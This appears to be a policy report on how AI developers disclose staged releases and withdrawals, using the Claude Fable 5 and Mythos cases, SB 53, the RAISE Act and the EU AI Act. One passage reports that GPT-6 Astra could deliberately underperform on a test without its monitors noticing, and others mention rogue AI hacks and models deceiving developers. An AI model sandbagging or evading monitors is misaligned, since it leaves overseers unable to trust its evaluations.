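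*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises customers to find every tool that could call a withdrawn model. Some software automatically picks the newest model, so a company may be using a model that nobody there chose. The firm also recommends checking whether a supplier is still sending requests to the withdrawn model, and recording when access stopped and what replaced the model.

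Customers should test a replacement model before they need it. A bank that has approved Fable for reviewing contracts can't assume that its rules allow another model to do that work, or that the other model will do it well enough. An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest substitute, but it wouldn't help if the government acted against the whole company, as it did with Anthropic in February. For work that can't stop, a customer needs a tested model from a second developer, or an open-weight model it can run itself.

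### What should reopen access

Before restoring a model, a developer should be able to show that:

1. Someone outside the company has reproduced the problem.
2. It has compared the result with what older and rival models can do.
3. The fix stops the reported method and close variations of it.
4. It has measured how many harmless requests the fix blocks.
5. It has searched its records for anyone who used the method before the fix.

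Anthropic did most of the first three with help from Amazon and CAISI, though it reported a success rate only for the method Amazon had found. *Redeploying Fable 5* has no figures for the fourth and no results for the fifth. The fifth matters because a new filter does nothing about flaws an attacker has already found, and it is another argument for Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

If the second check shows that the model gave attackers nothing new, the developer should restore access straight away and improve the filter while people use the model. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. A joint test by Anthropic and CAISI that weekend could probably have confirmed this, and Fable might have been back within days.

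## How release decisions are made public

Anyone following the June shutdown had to piece events together from Anthropic's statements, the commerce secretary's letters and news reports that quoted unnamed people. Information about an ordinary launch is almost as scattered. A developer announces the first customers in one place, reports test results in another and lists each plan's limits in a third. It often publishes nothing about why one group got access before another.

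### Where to look

| Source | Good evidence of | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post | Who gets the model that day, prices, promises to other customers | The company chooses which reasons to give |
| System card | Test results, known risks, safeguards | Seldom covers the order of customers |
| Risk report | Why the company thinks the remaining risk is acceptable | Often appears months before or after a launch |
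| Help page | Today's rules for each plan | The company overwrites it |
| API model list | Whether developers can use the model now, and which version | Doesn't cover the chat app |
| Cloud provider's notice | Dates and regions on that cloud | May use "generally available" in a different sense |
| Executives' posts | Late changes and candid remarks | Short and often imprecise |
| Leaks | Decisions the company hasn't announced | The source may have a motive or know only part of the story |

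Launch posts are fairly reliable about who has access, because customers quickly notice mistakes, but less reliable about motives. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 preview, it presented the limit partly as its own precaution, whereas Sam Altman wrote on social media that the government had requested it. But executives' posts can be imprecise about access, as Plus subscribers found when they looked for GPT-6 Astra in the ordinary chat window.

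System cards and their summaries can be frank about risk without explaining who gets a model first. In its launch-day safety overview for Astra, OpenAI listed the seven things it considered most important. One was that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it. None of the seven explained why members of Daybreak got the model before subscribers.

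Leaks sometimes fill such gaps, as they did with Altman's memo about GPT-5.6 and the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview. A leaked document can still mislead, because its author was writing for a particular audience. The safest approach is to look for two independent sources, such as a launch post and a customer who has used the model.

### Pages that change

Help pages show what customers can do now but are a poor record of what they could do last month, and product pages have the same problem. By late November, Anthropic's page for Mythos described version 5.2 in detail and had cut each earlier stage to a notice of a line or two. In the notice about the June shutdown, Anthropic apologises for the disruption but doesn't mention the government's order, although the next notice refers to export controls. The page gives the current price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output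 tokens, but no longer shows the April price for the first partners, which was $25 and $125 according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic links its notices to longer announcements, so readers can piece together some of the history with effort. An edited help page may leave no record of its earlier text. A customer that relies on particular terms, such as an exemption from data retention, should save a dated copy of them. Customers wouldn't need to do this if developers added dated entries instead of replacing old text, as Google Cloud does in its release notes.

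### What the law requires

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Limited preview | Normally covered | Normally covered | Probably covered if customers in the EU get the model |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries | Confidential risk summaries | Purely internal use mostly exempt |
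| What the company must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summary of training content, and sometimes safety summaries |
| What goes only to regulators | Internal-use summaries, reports of critical incidents | The same | Technical documents, full safety reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

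The EU penalty is much larger than California's for a big company. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

### California

American developers published system cards voluntarily until the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger developers deploys a new model, it must publish the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers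 can meet these requirements by including the information in a system card.

"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The GPT-5.6 preview would therefore normally count as deployment, even with only 20 customers. Giving a software company early access to a model so it can test it might not count.

SB 53 probably required Anthropic to publish a report on Mythos Preview too, even though the model wasn't on general sale, because Anthropic's partners used it on their own code. But the law required far less than the 244 pages Anthropic published.

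The public learns much less about models that stay inside the company. A large developer has to describe in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use. It sends summaries of its assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and the law exempts these summaries from public records requests. If Anthropic or OpenAI decided to keep its best model internal, as some of their staff want, outsiders might never see a report on it.

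Under the law, the state attorney general can also seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That could matter in disputes like the one over whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of a model with Critical abilities. A company can change its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it knowingly claimed to have limited a release to prevent a catastrophe when the real reason was a chip shortage. Not mentioning the shortage probably wouldn't break the rule. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to name the first customers to get a model, explain the order of access or say when others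 will get it.

The rules on incidents have a larger gap. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which generally means death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its exclusion a mistake.

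Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside assessment. The state has begun to strengthen outside assessment with two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognised system for independent AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

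### New York and other states

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's SB 53, including its definitions of "deploy" and of a critical incident. It gives companies 72 hours to report such an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. Because the definition of an incident is the same, the shorter deadline wouldn't have led to a report on Hugging Face.

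New York goes further: large developers will have to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The office can also consider adding publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could use that power to ask for the dates of a staged release or the general reasons for it, though a developer might argue that commercial timing has nothing to do with safety.

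Illinois has a similar law, whose publication requirements take effect on January 1, 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. It adds a requirement that large developers undergo yearly independent audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. An auditor could at least check whether a company followed its own release rules, which readers of a system card usually can't do.

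Congress might still override the states. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan draft bill that would block state laws on developing AI models for three years. As of December, nobody had formally introduced it, so developers should still prepare for New York's January deadline.

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company first supplies a model in the EU as part of its business, whether or not it charges. A preview for a few American firms might not trigger them, but Anthropic's June expansion of Project Glasswing probably did, since it reportedly gave access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

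A developer's internal use of a model is mostly exempt if it doesn't affect people's rights and isn't essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether a model that writes much of the developer's product code would qualify.

In the EU, every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers give most other information to the European Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the model. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a full safety report on each such model. They promise to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, which leaves them considerable discretion over whether to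 publish one.

The Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the office's first formal requests, which it sent on August 24 with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know more about a release decision than any published document shows.

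It is less certain that the office can use these powers quickly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

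### How developers score on disclosure

The best-known measure of openness is a yearly index led from Stanford University. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use the models after release. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

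Part of the fall comes from changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, which changed the set of companies in the average. A company could have published the same documents in both years and still lost points. The scores are therefore better for comparing companies within one year than for measuring a decline. They also predate SB 53, so they don't show whether the law has helped.

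*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that match each safety measure in a late draft of the code. This helps readers check whether a company has made a particular promise. But a matching passage doesn't show that the company keeps the promise, and a company may also do things it hasn't written about.

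Neither study tests whether a developer explains its release order, so a company could score well on training data without telling customers when they will get a model.

### What developers seldom disclose

Developers usually explain why they are holding a model back, but seldom how they ranked the customers who have to wait. For example, a shortage of computing capacity can explain why subscribers had to queue for Astra, but not why some were ahead of others.

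Developers also report how many partners they accept but not how many they turn away. Google said its Fairwind Program had more than 650 partners. If 700 organisations applied, almost any serious defender could get in, but if 10,000 applied, Google's choices were very consequential.

Developers often give only a vague date for later groups, or none at all, as with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. A developer may not know the date, particularly if it is still testing safeguards, but it could still give a range or say what has to happen first.

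Customers learn the least about government review because the US framework is secret. A business can't plan around a review without knowing what the reviewers want or how they decide the review is finished.

### Ten questions to ask about a release

Asking these questions should reveal most of the gaps in an announcement. The right-hand column applies them to Anthropic's April launch of Mythos Preview, based mainly on DeepLearning.AI's description.

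| Question | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Who can use the model now? | **Partly answered.** Anthropic named large partners such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, but more than 40 other organisations also got access. |
| 2. Why these customers? | **Answered.** They could fix important code before similar models spread. |
| 3. What is the danger, and what is the evidence? | **Partly.** Anthropic reported "thousands" of serious flaws, but not how many it had confirmed. |
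| 4. What may the first customers do? | **Answered.** They could look for flaws in code they control and patch them. |
| 5. What do they pay? | **Answered.** Anthropic gave token prices and offered $100 million in credits. |
| 6. Who comes next, and what has to happen first? | **Partly.** Anthropic had no plan to release this model generally. Similar models might follow once it had better safeguards, but it gave no date. |
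| 7. How many organisations did the developer turn away, and why? | **Not answered.** |
| 8. What did any government see or ask for? | **Not answered in detail.** Anthropic called for cooperation with governments, but DeepLearning.AI mentions no terms of review. |
| 9. Can outsiders check the main claims? | **Partly.** They could examine patched flaws in OpenBSD and Linux, but 99% of the flaws remained unfixed. |
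| 10. Will the developer report back? | **Answered.** Anthropic promised to share what the project learned, and published a progress report in May. |

Anthropic was open about the organisations it had chosen and told everyone else much less. A security firm outside the project could learn why Anthropic valued its partners, but not how close the firm had come to being chosen or when it might get a similar model.

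OpenAI did not name the organisations that got GPT-5.6 first, but it told other customers to expect a broad release within weeks. Most of those customers probably cared more about when they would get the model than about who got it first.

A customer planning a budget needs the fifth and sixth answers, and a journalist looking for favouritism needs the first and seventh. The third and ninth matter most for judging DeepLearning.AI's suspicion of a publicity stunt, because a company that wants attention benefits from frightening claims that nobody can check yet.

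### When withholding detail is reasonable

Some secrecy protects people. Details of unpatched flaws would help attackers immediately, and a precise account of how the safeguards work might too. The group that got into Mythos Preview without permission went through a supplier, so a full list of partners and vendors could also give attackers a list of targets. A volunteer who maintains one piece of open-source software has more reason to stay anonymous than Apple or Microsoft, which Anthropic named and which have large security teams.

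Companies also have commercial reasons to keep release plans private. A rival can time its own launch around an announced date, and customers get angry when a developer misses one. A contract may require the company to keep a partner's name private. These reasons are legitimate, but secrecy mainly protects the developer and leaves customers unable to plan. A developer can avoid much of this problem by giving a rough date and saying that it may change.

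Security is a weak reason to withhold the number of rejected applicants, the general order in which plans get access, or the fact that chips are in short supply, because an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from them. A developer that withholds this kind of information is more likely to be avoiding embarrassment or protecting its bargaining power than acting for safety.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If so, lawmakers could extend a rule in SB 53 to cover release decisions. The rule lets a developer remove sensitive material from its published safety documents, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Under the extended rule, a company might write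 that it had withheld the names of 12 partners because they run power grids. Readers could then judge whether the reason made sense, and an investigator could check it later.
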